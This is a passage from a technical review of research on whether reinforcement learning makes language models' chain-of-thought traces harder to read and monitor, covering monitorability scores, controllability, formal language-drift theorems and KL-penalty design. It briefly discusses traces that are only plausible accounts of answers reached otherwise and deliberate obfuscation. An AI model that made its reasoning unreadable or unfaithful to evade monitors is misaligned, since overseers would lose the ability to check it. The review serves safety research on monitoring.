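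Xiong and colleagues also tried adding instruction-following data late in training. After 600 steps on the other data, 600 steps on this data raised peak monitorability to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the 1.5B model. Runs that never used it peaked at 0.542 and 0.420. The comparison is uneven, because the combined runs had 1,200 steps and the others had 800. But the other data produced only small late gains in its own runs, so the switch of data probably explains most of the difference. The switch also made a monitorability curve that had levelled off rise again.

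Two shorter experiments varied other settings while training the 1.5B model on maths for 400 steps. Raising the maximum output length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29 but slightly increased accuracy. Average monitorability was 0.21 when the model trained on hard problems, which it solved in at most half of its attempts, and 0.39 when it trained on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model finds too few correct answers on hard problems to develop consistent habits through RL.

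These results are not evidence that early RL makes traces clearer, because the monitor looks for an explicit mention of the hint, and a model that repeats more of the question in its trace will score better. Xiong and colleagues found signs of this: monitorability rose as the trace and the answer paid more attention to the question, and fell as the answer paid more attention to the trace. They warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability, because the trace may be only a plausible account of an answer that the model reached by other means. In a second test, they altered the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the answer followed. The results agreed well with the main score for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model.

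Monitorability was also higher when the model's outputs were more predictable. On medical questions, the 1.5B model's monitorability had a correlation of −0.82 with its entropy (average uncertainty about the next token). This fits the SPAR results, where nonsense appeared when training settings pushed entropy up. Ordinary RL tends to lower entropy, which may be one reason short runs at ordinary settings look harmless. But low entropy only means that the model is consistent, so its reasoning could still be consistently hard to read.

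### What falling controllability implies

The CoT-Control paper (March 2026) reports that controllability fell more than tenfold over the RL checkpoints of open models. This appears to be good for monitoring, because high controllability is the warning sign.

The drop in controllability implies very little about readability. Suppose one checkpoint reasons in plain English and avoids a forbidden word in 20% of traces, while a later one avoids it in only 2%. The later checkpoint could be writing equally plain English or the clipped notes of the delivery example. The drop does mean that if a heavily trained model starts to write obscurely, prompting it to write more plainly is unlikely to help much.

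Trace length could also explain part of the fall. If a model has a 2% chance of using a forbidden word in any one sentence, it will avoid the word throughout a 20-sentence trace about 67% of the time, but throughout a 140-sentence trace only about 6% of the time. The success rate drops more than tenfold even though the model controls each sentence equally well. RL often makes traces longer, so a controllability curve should be shown with a length curve. The starting level also matters, because a fall from 30% to 3% is a bigger change in behaviour than a fall from 2% to 0.2%.

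### Prolonged runs without a readability score

The open runs most informative about large amounts of RL seem to have no readability scores. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train the same R1-distilled 1.5B model on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average scores rose by 14.7 points on maths, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from RL quickly fixing a formatting error, as the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets even on easy puzzles.

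The number of steps is less certain. Liu, Diao and colleagues mention stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU-hours on their 32 GPUs is 500 hours, or 1.8 million seconds. If a step is a round of generating 4,096 outputs, 200,000 steps would leave 9 seconds per round. If a step is a weight update, with four per round, 200,000 steps would leave 36 seconds per round. Both seem very short for generating that much text and then training on it, so I trust the GPU-hours more than the step count.

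The run had eight stages, and the researchers changed the settings between stages when progress stalled or something went wrong. They tracked accuracy, output length, entropy and distance from a reference model. In the third stage, after they added the instruction-following data, output length jumped because the model kept repeating its answer and didn't stop. They then penalised outputs that failed to end properly, and length came down a little. A judge who read the whole output would probably have recorded a drop in readability and then a recovery due to the penalty.

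Scores for this run would be especially useful for two reasons. First, it used a sampling temperature of 1.2 throughout, between the SPAR control's 1.0 and the 1.3 at which that group saw little nonsense, but it trained for far longer. Second, Sullivan and Koller expect drift when RL teaches a model something new, and their evidence that RL can do this is *ProRL*, another 2025 paper on prolonged training by many of the same NVIDIA researchers. If Sullivan and Koller are right, drift should appear in long runs like these.

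No published readability scores seem to exist for the traces in *Scaling Up RL* or *ProRL*, or for those of Olmo 3, an open model family whose checkpoints would make the scoring fairly easy. *BroRL* (2025) scales RL differently, by sampling many more outputs for each question, and argues that this makes updates more stable. It analyses the probability of correct outputs, not their readability. NVIDIA released the final 1.5B model, so anyone could compare its traces with those of the starting model. With only two points, the comparison could show whether readability fell, but not whether it fell steadily, levelled off or recovered.

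### The series compared

Four of the groups used the same R1-distilled 1.5B model, so a quirk of that model could affect more than half of the rows below. Output totals are estimates based on each group's reported settings.

| Study | Amount of RL | What was measured | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, GSM8K | 234 steps, about 150,000 outputs | Nonsense tokens in traces | Gradual worsening at temperature 1.5 with an entropy bonus, little change otherwise |
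| SPAR, Big-Math | About 64,000 problems, 320,000 outputs | Judge's readability rating | Some nonsense later in training at temperature 1.5, possibly after an early improvement |
| *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* | Successive checkpoints of one 1.5B model | Language mixing | Rise from 25% to the 100% ceiling |
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | 20,000 problems per task, about 160,000 outputs | Whether the trace affects the answer (CIR) and is enough to reach it (SR) | Mixed over 40 tasks; on eight selected tasks, a quick fall to near zero, or a rise after fine-tuning on worked solutions |
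| Xiong and colleagues | 800 steps, 1.6 million outputs | Monitorability | Early rise, then a plateau or slight decline, depending on the data |
| CoT-Control paper | RL checkpoints of open models | Controllability | Fall by more than a factor of ten |
| Liu, Diao and colleagues | Eight stages, about 16,000 GPU-hours | Accuracy, output length, entropy and distance from a reference model | No readability curve |

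## Whether outcome rewards alone cause drift

The SPAR runs, reported in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, produced nonsense mainly at high sampling temperatures, so they provide little evidence about what the outcome reward does on its own. Sullivan and Koller address that question directly, with three theorems and an experiment. No one seems to have published a reply or replication yet.

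### How the drift measure works

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as its expected KL divergence from human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $z$ a trace and $y$ an answer. $P^{HL}(z,y \mid x)$ is the probability that people, asked $x$, would write that trace followed by that answer. Drift is the log of the ratio of people's probability of writing a reply to the model's, averaged over human replies and then over questions. If people are four times as likely as the model to write a certain solution, that solution contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, weighted by how often people write it. A model that writes exactly as people do has a drift of zero.

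Because the average runs over human text, the measure heavily penalizes a model that never writes something people sometimes write. A model that never makes a mistake has infinite drift, since people do make mistakes. The penalty for writing things people never would is much smaller. A model that produces gibberish half the time and otherwise writes like a person has a drift of only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The measure covers the answer as well as the trace, which matters for the third theorem.

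### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller prove in Theorem 1 that RL permits unlimited drift, counting any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls as a possible RL run. For each question, they pair the trace that people are least likely to write with the best answer. Each checkpoint gives that pair more probability and everything else less, and the reward never falls because the answer is right. If the starting model wrote like people, the drift is about 2.3 when the model's original behavior holds 10% of the probability and about 6.9 when it holds 0.1%. The drift keeps growing as that share approaches zero.

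This proves that such a run could exist, but not that training would find it. Sullivan and Koller say that RL provides a setting in which drift can arise but doesn't itself cause it. Outcome rewards also put some indirect pressure on the trace. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding answers already encourages correct reasoning. That would favour sound traces, but it would protect clear wording only where unclear wording leads to wrong answers.

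Under **Theorem 2**, supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can drift. The loss rises whenever the model gives low probability to the example traces. As long as the loss never exceeds its starting value, the model can't move arbitrarily far from the examples, and therefore can't move arbitrarily far from human language.

The ceiling may be very high, because one factor in it is the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the source of the examples would produce it. If people write some phrase once in a thousand solutions and the source produces it once in a billion, that factor is at least a million. The proof also assumes that the source gives every possible text some probability. Real datasets are finite, and a model that memorises the single worked solution to each question gives almost no probability to the other solutions people would write, so its drift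 on those questions has no ceiling. The theorem compares maximum drift, so a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular RL run, as Sullivan and Koller note.

Theorem 3 shows that, for any finite limit on drift, the model with the highest expected reward within the limit has a lower expected reward than some model with larger but still finite drift. The proof starts from a perfect model, which always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, and the perfect model assigns these zero probability, so its drift is infinite. The best model within the limit is therefore imperfect, and mixing in a little of the perfect model would raise its expected reward. The mixture's drift must exceed the limit, because the original model was already the best within it.

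Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the frontier with this kind of RL. This would be the paper's most important result if it were true of readability.

### Does the third theorem apply to readability?

The divergence splits into one part for the trace and another for the answer given the trace:

$$D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

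The proof of Theorem 3 uses only the fact that the perfect model never gives a wrong answer, and it places no condition on the traces. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, whatever trace they write. A model copies the human distribution of traces exactly, so the first part is zero, and then gives the right answer with some higher probability:

| Probability of the right answer | Drift from the trace | Drift from the answer |
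|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Every trace in this table is plain English, yet at 99.9% accuracy the drift equals that of a model that writes gibberish about 88% of the time. If the limit applied only to the trace, the model in this table could reach the maximum reward with no drift.

Sullivan and Koller reply that the meaning of the trace has then changed. Suppose a model adds up two flocks of sheep in its trace and gets 240, but always follows that trace with the correct answer, 260. A person would take the trace to mean 240. For this model, the words no longer have their usual meaning, just as "Mike has a hat" stopped being a plain description in the picture game. The reply is right for a trace like this, and the change would matter to anyone using the trace to predict what the model will do.

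But it doesn't cover every way of exceeding the limit. Suppose a trace reasons correctly to 260, and people who write it then give that answer 98% of the time because they sometimes slip. A model that gives that answer 99.99% of the time has drifted by about 0.09, although the meaning of the trace hasn't changed. This part of the drift has no upper limit in theory, but it would reach 1 only at an error rate of about one in $10^{24}$.

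A model could also write only those solutions that people write when they get the question right. Each output would then be an ordinary human solution with its ordinary meaning. Its drift would still be infinite, because the model never writes the wrong solutions that people sometimes write. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the model's text and asks how unusual that text is for a person, gives a very different result:

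$$D_{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,P^{HL}\big) = \ln\frac{1}{P^{HL}(\text{right answer} \mid x)}$$

For a question that people get right 60% of the time, this is 0.51. For one that they get right once in a million attempts, it is 13.8, or about 0.014 per token over a 1,000-token trace. Under the reversed measure, a limit above that value does not reduce reward. Theorem 1 loses little of its strength, because a 1,000-token trace in which each token has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in human text would score about 9,200.

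Theorem 3 is therefore correct for the measure that Sullivan and Koller chose, but it doesn't show that keeping traces readable lowers performance. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on why the wording becomes unreadable. *towards a typology of strange llm chains of thought*, a LessWrong post, lists six possible causes that can operate together, including a new and better language, deliberate obfuscation and natural drift. Forbidding the strange wording should reduce accuracy if it helps the model reason more efficiently, but could have little effect if it is only a side effect of training.

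The closest evidence on whether keeping reasoning readable reduces performance comes from multilingual models. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used GRPO to train models on maths problems translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. The traces reverted to the model's dominant pretraining language, more so on harder tasks, and rewarding the model for staying in the question's language traded off against performance. DeepSeek also reported that its own language reward slightly reduced performance. But the dominant language is a human language too, so these results show that controlling which language a trace uses can reduce performance, not that readable reasoning in the model's strongest language would be worse than unreadable reasoning.

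### When answers and traces separate without RL

A model's traces can fail to support its answers even when training used no outcome rewards. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic word problems, using only supervised training on valid traces. The problems had a known structure, so a program could check each step. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Over half of those traces passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

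Some of those correct answers were probably luck, since a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Even so, the result complicates Sullivan and Koller's reply. A model trained only to imitate valid traces also gives answers that don't follow from its traces when the problems get harder, so such answers alone don't show that RL has changed the meaning of the words.

Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training traces, which gives a rough idea of how much disorder a model can tolerate. A model trained on traces with lightly shuffled tokens (the 10% setting) produced no traces that passed the checks, but its accuracy on the hardest problems was 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. At the 30% setting, accuracy fell to 27.8%. When each training trace came from an unrelated problem, the models still answered 82% of familiar problems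 correctly, mostly because the short ones were easy, but they did no better than the luck baseline on the hardest.

Outcome RL might work similarly. Training would discourage severe disorder on hard problems because it would lower the reward, but would do little to remove mild disorder, which wouldn't affect the reward. Drift could then level off well before the traces became gibberish. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from small supervised models in an artificial setting with a fixed trace format.

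### The theorems give no rate

The theorems don't predict how much drift to expect after a given amount of training, even if all their assumptions hold. In the sequence that proves Theorem 1, the starting model keeps a share of $1/(n+1)$ of the probability at checkpoint $n$. If the starting model writes as people do, drift at checkpoint 100 is about 4.6. The proof also works with a share of $1/2^n$, which gives a drift of 69 at that checkpoint, or $1/(1+\ln(n+1))$, which gives 1.7. A run that never drifts also satisfies the theorem, which concerns only the worst case.

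The rate of drift would depend on how often an odd habit appears and how much more reward it earns than ordinary writing. In a simple model where 1% of traces initially contain a private shorthand and each training step raises the odds of using it by 1%, half of all traces would contain it after about 460 steps. If each step raises the odds by 0.1%, that would take about 4,600 steps. In both cases the share rises slowly, then quickly, and flattens as it nears 100%. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits, but researchers could try the same approach on unreadable writing.

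Observed changes also seem to be much smaller than the theorems permit. *Sparse but Critical* compared base models with their RL-trained versions and found that only a small fraction of token distributions had changed. Those few changes could still harm readability if they affected the words that name quantities or connect steps.

### RL against supervised training

Sullivan and Koller trained Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. They trained each model both with RL and by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's worked solutions. After searching for the best settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five seeds, for 30 runs. The RL runs used DAPO's variant of GRPO and sampled at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.5, so the high temperatures that led to the SPAR group's nonsense can't explain these results.

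Three small models then predicted each answer from part of the trace. Sullivan and Koller subtracted the supervised model's score from the RL model's score at each of the ten cut points and summarised the differences as an area under the curve. A negative value means the RL traces were harder to follow. They compared the best checkpoint of each run and then checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
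|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, first answer correct | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Before training, last answer correct | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy after RL | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gap with sibling models as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
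| Gap with sibling models as readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

These areas probably treat the cut points as one unit apart. If the horizontal axis were instead the fraction of the trace, from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's gap of +0.56 would require an implausible average difference of 62 percentage points, including at the 0% cut, where there is no trace to read. With cut points one unit apart, Llama's −0.24 is an average difference of about 3 points per cut, or about 7 points at each of the last four cuts if the whole difference came from them. This is a modest loss of legibility, and the confidence intervals matter when interpreting it.

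Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their traces. When they swapped in a trace from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by about 0.6 to 0.7 for the RL-trained Llama, 0.3 to 0.5 for the RL-trained Gemma and 0.8 to 0.9 for Qwen. In one of the supervised Gemma checkpoints they chose for similar accuracy, it fell by only 0.05, so the matched comparison for Gemma is the weakest of the three.

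### New tasks and behaviour sharpening

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. The reward depended only on the last answer in an output, and the base models kept going after the first. A model that often got the first answer right could therefore gain a lot just by learning to stop there.

Before training, Qwen's first answer was correct in 41% of cases, and its last answer was correct in another 20%. RL raised its accuracy from 20% to 79%, so learning to stop after its first answer could account for about two thirds of the gain. The same figure is less than a third for Llama and less than a fifth for Gemma. Those two had to learn to solve problems they mostly couldn't solve before. In Sullivan and Koller's account, the pressure that produces new behaviour also makes new ways of writing more likely, as a side effect. When the base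 model can already do the task, they say, RL tends to stay close to the starting model, and its language barely changes. They take this idea from *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper that argues that RL prefers solutions with low KL divergence from the base model.

The account also has to fit the fact that Gemma drifted less than Llama, although the task was harder for it. Sullivan and Koller point out that a model learns little from RL when almost every attempt fails. If a model is right 1% of the time, about 53% of groups of 64 outputs contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing to the update. Drift should then be small on easy tasks, larger on difficult ones and small again on nearly impossible ones. The same model could go through these stages as its training tasks get harder.

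The evidence for this account comes from three models, one of which didn't drift. The models differ in pretraining and size as well as arithmetic skill, and any of these differences could matter. A stronger test would be to train a single model on several tasks of increasing difficulty. Xiong and colleagues came close to this. They found lower monitorability after training on hard problems than on easy ones, but monitorability can fall while the writing stays clear.

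Part of the gap between the RL and supervised models may come from supervised training making traces easier to follow, since the supervised models learned to imitate short, tidy solutions. Showing that RL made traces less readable would require a comparison with the starting model, but Sullivan and Koller report no legibility score for the models before training.

The order of the text probably matters as well. In one published pair, about a man selling DVDs, the supervised Llama starts calculating immediately, while the RL-trained Llama first restates how many customers came and how many bought one DVD each. A reader who sees only the first 40% of the RL trace therefore sees less of the calculation, even though the English is clear. Other examples show actual drift. To subtract 2 from 25, the RL-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23", and in the DVD problem it called a number of DVDs a number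 of customers. A person can follow both, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in their runs is as unreadable as some traces from frontier models.

### Separate runs drift in different directions

For the last two rows of the table, Sullivan and Koller replaced the three outside readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. In Llama and Gemma, the RL runs were worse at following one another's reasoning than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same data can't be relied on to monitor another run. In Qwen, which showed no drift with the outside readers, the RL runs followed one another better than the supervised runs did.

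This is plausible, but the supervised runs had an advantage because they all imitated the same worked solutions and so learned a common style. Separate RL runs have no shared text to copy. Their lower mutual legibility may therefore reflect the lack of a common target, not how far each run moved from human language. The SPAR group did find some of the same stray tokens in runs with different seeds, so the starting model also seems to influence the direction of drift. A developer who wants to use a sibling model as a monitor would need to test it on traces from the run being monitored.

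### Pressure to write densely

Frontier developers rarely train on outcome rewards alone, and other pressures can change a model's writing in ways that look like drift. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) propose in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that training for maths, code and reasoning, together with limits on context length, favours dense text over clear text. They measured features that slow human readers down, such as rare word combinations, clauses that drop an optional "that", and long stacks of nouns. Nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than people did in comparable text. The study covered conversations, coding sessions and essays, not reasoning traces.

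To separate these choices from the content, Clark and colleagues translated the text into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Within the open Olmo family, the excess of rare word combinations over the translated version grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model. That fits the idea that RL makes writing harder to read, but the steps between those models also include supervised training. Scores also don't always rise from one release to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

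They then fine-tuned a model with a length penalty. It learned to do the task in fewer tokens by choosing the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, such as "the house the contractors built" over "the house that was built by the contractors", and the preference spread to kinds of phrasing it hadn't been trained on. Because the length penalty was added to the outcome reward, this result doesn't show that outcome rewards alone cause drift. A preference for shorter phrasing also doesn't fit Sullivan and Koller's examples well, since their RL-trained models often wrote more than the supervised ones.

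### Missing experiments

Sullivan and Koller scored only one or two checkpoints per run, so they have no curve of legibility over training. They used one dataset because they found no other that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. They also did not test Theorem 3 experimentally. They plan to add that test and more datasets in later versions of the paper.

Their code is public and each run fits on a single GPU, so other researchers could score the starting model and a series of checkpoints with fairly little compute. For Theorem 3, the useful experiment would reward correct answers, penalise unusual wording in the trace, and check whether accuracy falls as the penalty increases. The penalty would apply only to the trace, since penalising the whole output would also punish the model for becoming more reliable.

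## What the KL penalty does, and what happens without it

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a KL penalty, which can indirectly affect the wording of traces. It discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before RL. Many open recipes have since removed the penalty or made it very small. If it was helping to keep traces readable, developers could reverse some of the recent decline by changing one setting. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence is limited to arithmetic and experiments that mostly measured accuracy.

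### The penalty, token by token

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is a whole output (trace and answer), $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The reward arrives once, at the end of the output, while the penalty builds up along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the charge for token $t$:

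$$\beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

At each token, the software gives both models the text that the model in training has written so far, $y_{<t}$, and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If the model gives "therefore" a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). If the model gives the stray word "Schedulers" 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.00001, the token adds about 9.9 nats. A token adds a negative amount when the model gives it a lower probability than the reference does, but the average over many outputs can't fall below zero.

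The KL penalty averages over the model's own text, whereas Sullivan and Koller define drift with an average over human text. The penalty is therefore large when the model adds strange phrases and small when it stops using ordinary ones.

### Summing or averaging

Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, for a total of 50 nats. Its cost depends on the coefficient and on whether the software adds up the tokens or averages them:

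| Divergence charged | Cost at β = 0.001 | Cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the trace, 50 nats | 0.05 | 5 |
| Average per token, 0.05 nats | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) subtracts the summed penalty from the reward when it uses PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, the trace scores 0.95 with $\beta = 0.001$ and −4 with $\beta = 0.1$. The second score is worse than the 0 an unchanged model gets for a wrong answer. A model can score at least 0 by staying at the reference, so the best model under the summed penalty never diverges from it by more than $1/\beta$ nats. That limit is 10 nats at 0.1. At 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, or one nat per token in this trace, which hardly restricts the model.

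A KL penalty summed over tokens grows with the length of the trace. At the same divergence per token, a 10,000-token trace incurs ten times the penalty of a 1,000-token trace, which encourages shorter traces. Averaging over tokens removes that effect but makes the penalty on the 1,000-token trace 1,000 times smaller.

GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. In the form that *DAPO* gives before changing it, token $t$ of output $i$ contributes

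$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

$A_i$ is the output's advantage, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $\varepsilon$ is the width of the clipping rule. The software averages these contributions over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs to the question. Because it averages both the advantage and the penalty over tokens, output length doesn't change their relative weight, and the two trade off at each token.

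The size of that contest follows from the estimate of the divergence in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model:

$$\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi}-1$$

Differentiating this shows that the penalty pushes a token's log-probability down with strength $\beta(1-\pi_{ref}/\pi)$, which can't exceed $\beta$ even for a token that the reference would almost never write. For a token that is ten times as likely under the model as under the reference, the push is $0.9\beta$, or 0.0009 at a coefficient of 0.001. A correct output in a group with four right answers out of 16 pushes the same token up with strength 1.73.

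A small KL penalty in the loss should limit chance drift much more than drift that earns reward. If a phrase appears mostly in correct outputs, the reward reinforces it too strongly for a small penalty to remove it. If a phrase is equally common in correct and incorrect outputs, the reward has no net effect on it, so even a weak penalty could remove it over thousands of updates.

When the KL term is in the reward, the penalty for the whole trace changes the advantage of every token in it, so an early choice that leads into strange text becomes less likely. When the term is in the loss, each token is penalized only for its own divergence. A KL coefficient of 0.001 gives readers little idea of how strongly the penalty constrained the model unless the paper also reports where the term sits and how the software averages it.

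### Why open recipes dropped the term

The KL penalty comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a learned reward model scores outputs. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so the penalty keeps the trained model's outputs within the range where the scores are reliable. A rule that compares a number with the known answer stays correct however much the model changes, so the paper concludes that with such a rule the penalty may be unnecessary and may restrict learning too much.

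That is a good argument about the accuracy of the reward, but it leaves out wording, which the penalty may have protected as a side effect.

DAPO drops the term because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, which it says makes the restriction unnecessary. Someone who cares about readable traces could see the same observation as a reason to keep the penalty. In *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models, the French company Mistral gives a different reason for dropping it: the model diverged substantially even with the penalty, and the benefit didn't justify the compute needed to keep a reference copy. The reference copy also has to process every output, so the penalty takes extra memory and time at each step.

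*LANG* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in several languages, describes setting the KL coefficient to zero as common practice. Its own recipe drops the KL term and makes the reward depend on language consistency. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without the penalty. However, the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as recipes that kept it and still improved substantially.

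Mistral's claim that models diverge even with the penalty conflicts with the Skywork experiment, in which researchers added the penalty while continuing RL from a partly trained checkpoint. The divergence fell quickly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, levelled off. Mistral doesn't report a comparison with and without the penalty, so the coefficient it tried may have been too small.

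The divergence in the Skywork run must have been above zero when the penalty was introduced, so the reference was an earlier model than the checkpoint. If the wording had drifted during the first stage, the penalty would probably have reversed some of that drift. Readability can decline and then recover in this way, but in this run the penalty also stalled accuracy.

### What the comparisons measured

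Hu and colleagues trained a 7B model with the penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. The run without it had the highest average accuracy on three benchmarks and the longest traces. Removing the penalty also worked better in a second test, on a Llama 3.1 model that had already learned to reason from examples. The researchers also counted outputs containing one of five expressions that signal second thoughts, such as "wait," and "alternatively,", and read samples from around step 680, where accuracy and length suddenly rose together. Neither analysis compares the wording of traces with and without the penalty.

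Other comparisons found small effects. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.0% and average length from 763 to 779 tokens. With that paper's own reward, which also favours short answers, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) got better results with a coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several small values and settled on zero to save compute. In *RLP* (2025), which applies RL during pretraining, a penalty towards a fixed reference did not improve results overall and increased memory use and the time per step.

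By contrast, two studies of models that take images or video as input found the penalty useful. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), the model without the penalty learned faster on visual maths problems but later got worse, while the model with it kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout. *APO* attributes the difference to forgetting. A model that forgets general knowledge as it moves away from its starting point could plausibly lose some of its ordinary writing habits too, but neither study measured that.

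*Echo Chamber* (2025) comes closest to testing how the KL penalty affects the text. It pretrained models of only 150 million parameters on known mixtures of synthetic maths data, then tracked which dataset's format their solutions followed during RL. With coefficients of 0 and 0.001, the models converged on a single format, in which each solution is a short program. Only a high coefficient, 0.01, changed this. At the values most people use, the penalty made no visible difference to the format. All the formats were readable, so the result is about style rather than readability.

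| Work | KL coefficient | Tracked besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0, with no comparison | Length and entropy, with a remark that overlong outputs often contained gibberish |
| Magistral | 0, with no comparison | A remark that early runs without language constraints mixed English, Chinese and Russian |
| Hu and colleagues | 0, against a penalty in the loss or the reward | Length |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | 0, against several positive values | Distance from the reference |
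| *Self-Aligned Reward* | With and without | Length |
| *Echo Chamber* | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Format of the solutions |

Mistral's remarks on mixed languages and DAPO's on gibberish both come from training recipes without the KL penalty, but they aren't evidence that removing it caused either. Mistral described the mixed-language outputs as coherent, and DAPO associates gibberish with excessively high entropy.

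### Moving the reference

Some recipes keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. ProRL, NVIDIA's work on prolonged training, used a small coefficient and periodically reset the reference to the current model. Each reset returns the divergence to zero, so the penalty covers only the change since the last reset.

Resetting the reference model lets total drift grow while the penalty stays small. Suppose the model's moves between resets each add 0.5 nats to a typical trace. With a coefficient of 0.001 and the divergence summed over tokens, the penalty is 0.0005, and it is still at most 0.0005 after 20 such intervals. If the moves are unrelated, the divergences roughly add, putting the model about 10 nats from the original. If they all go the same way, divergence grows with the square of the number of moves, as it does between two bell curves that slide apart, and the total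 is about 200 nats. With a fixed reference, the penalty for that would be 0.2, or 400 times as much. Resets therefore understate drift most when it is steady and in one direction, which is the kind that matters most for readability.

The KL penalty's reference model is reset to keep training stable. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, which can make a model suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Resetting the reference at fixed intervals lets the model change gradually. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also steer training towards solutions where the learned reward is more accurate. Neither result is about how far the model's language moves from the original.

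In the extreme case, the reference is the version of the model that wrote the current batch, as in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), which uses a coefficient of 0.001. At the first update on each batch, the model and its reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty has an effect only if the model is updated again on the same batch, and it does not limit how far the model can move over a whole run.

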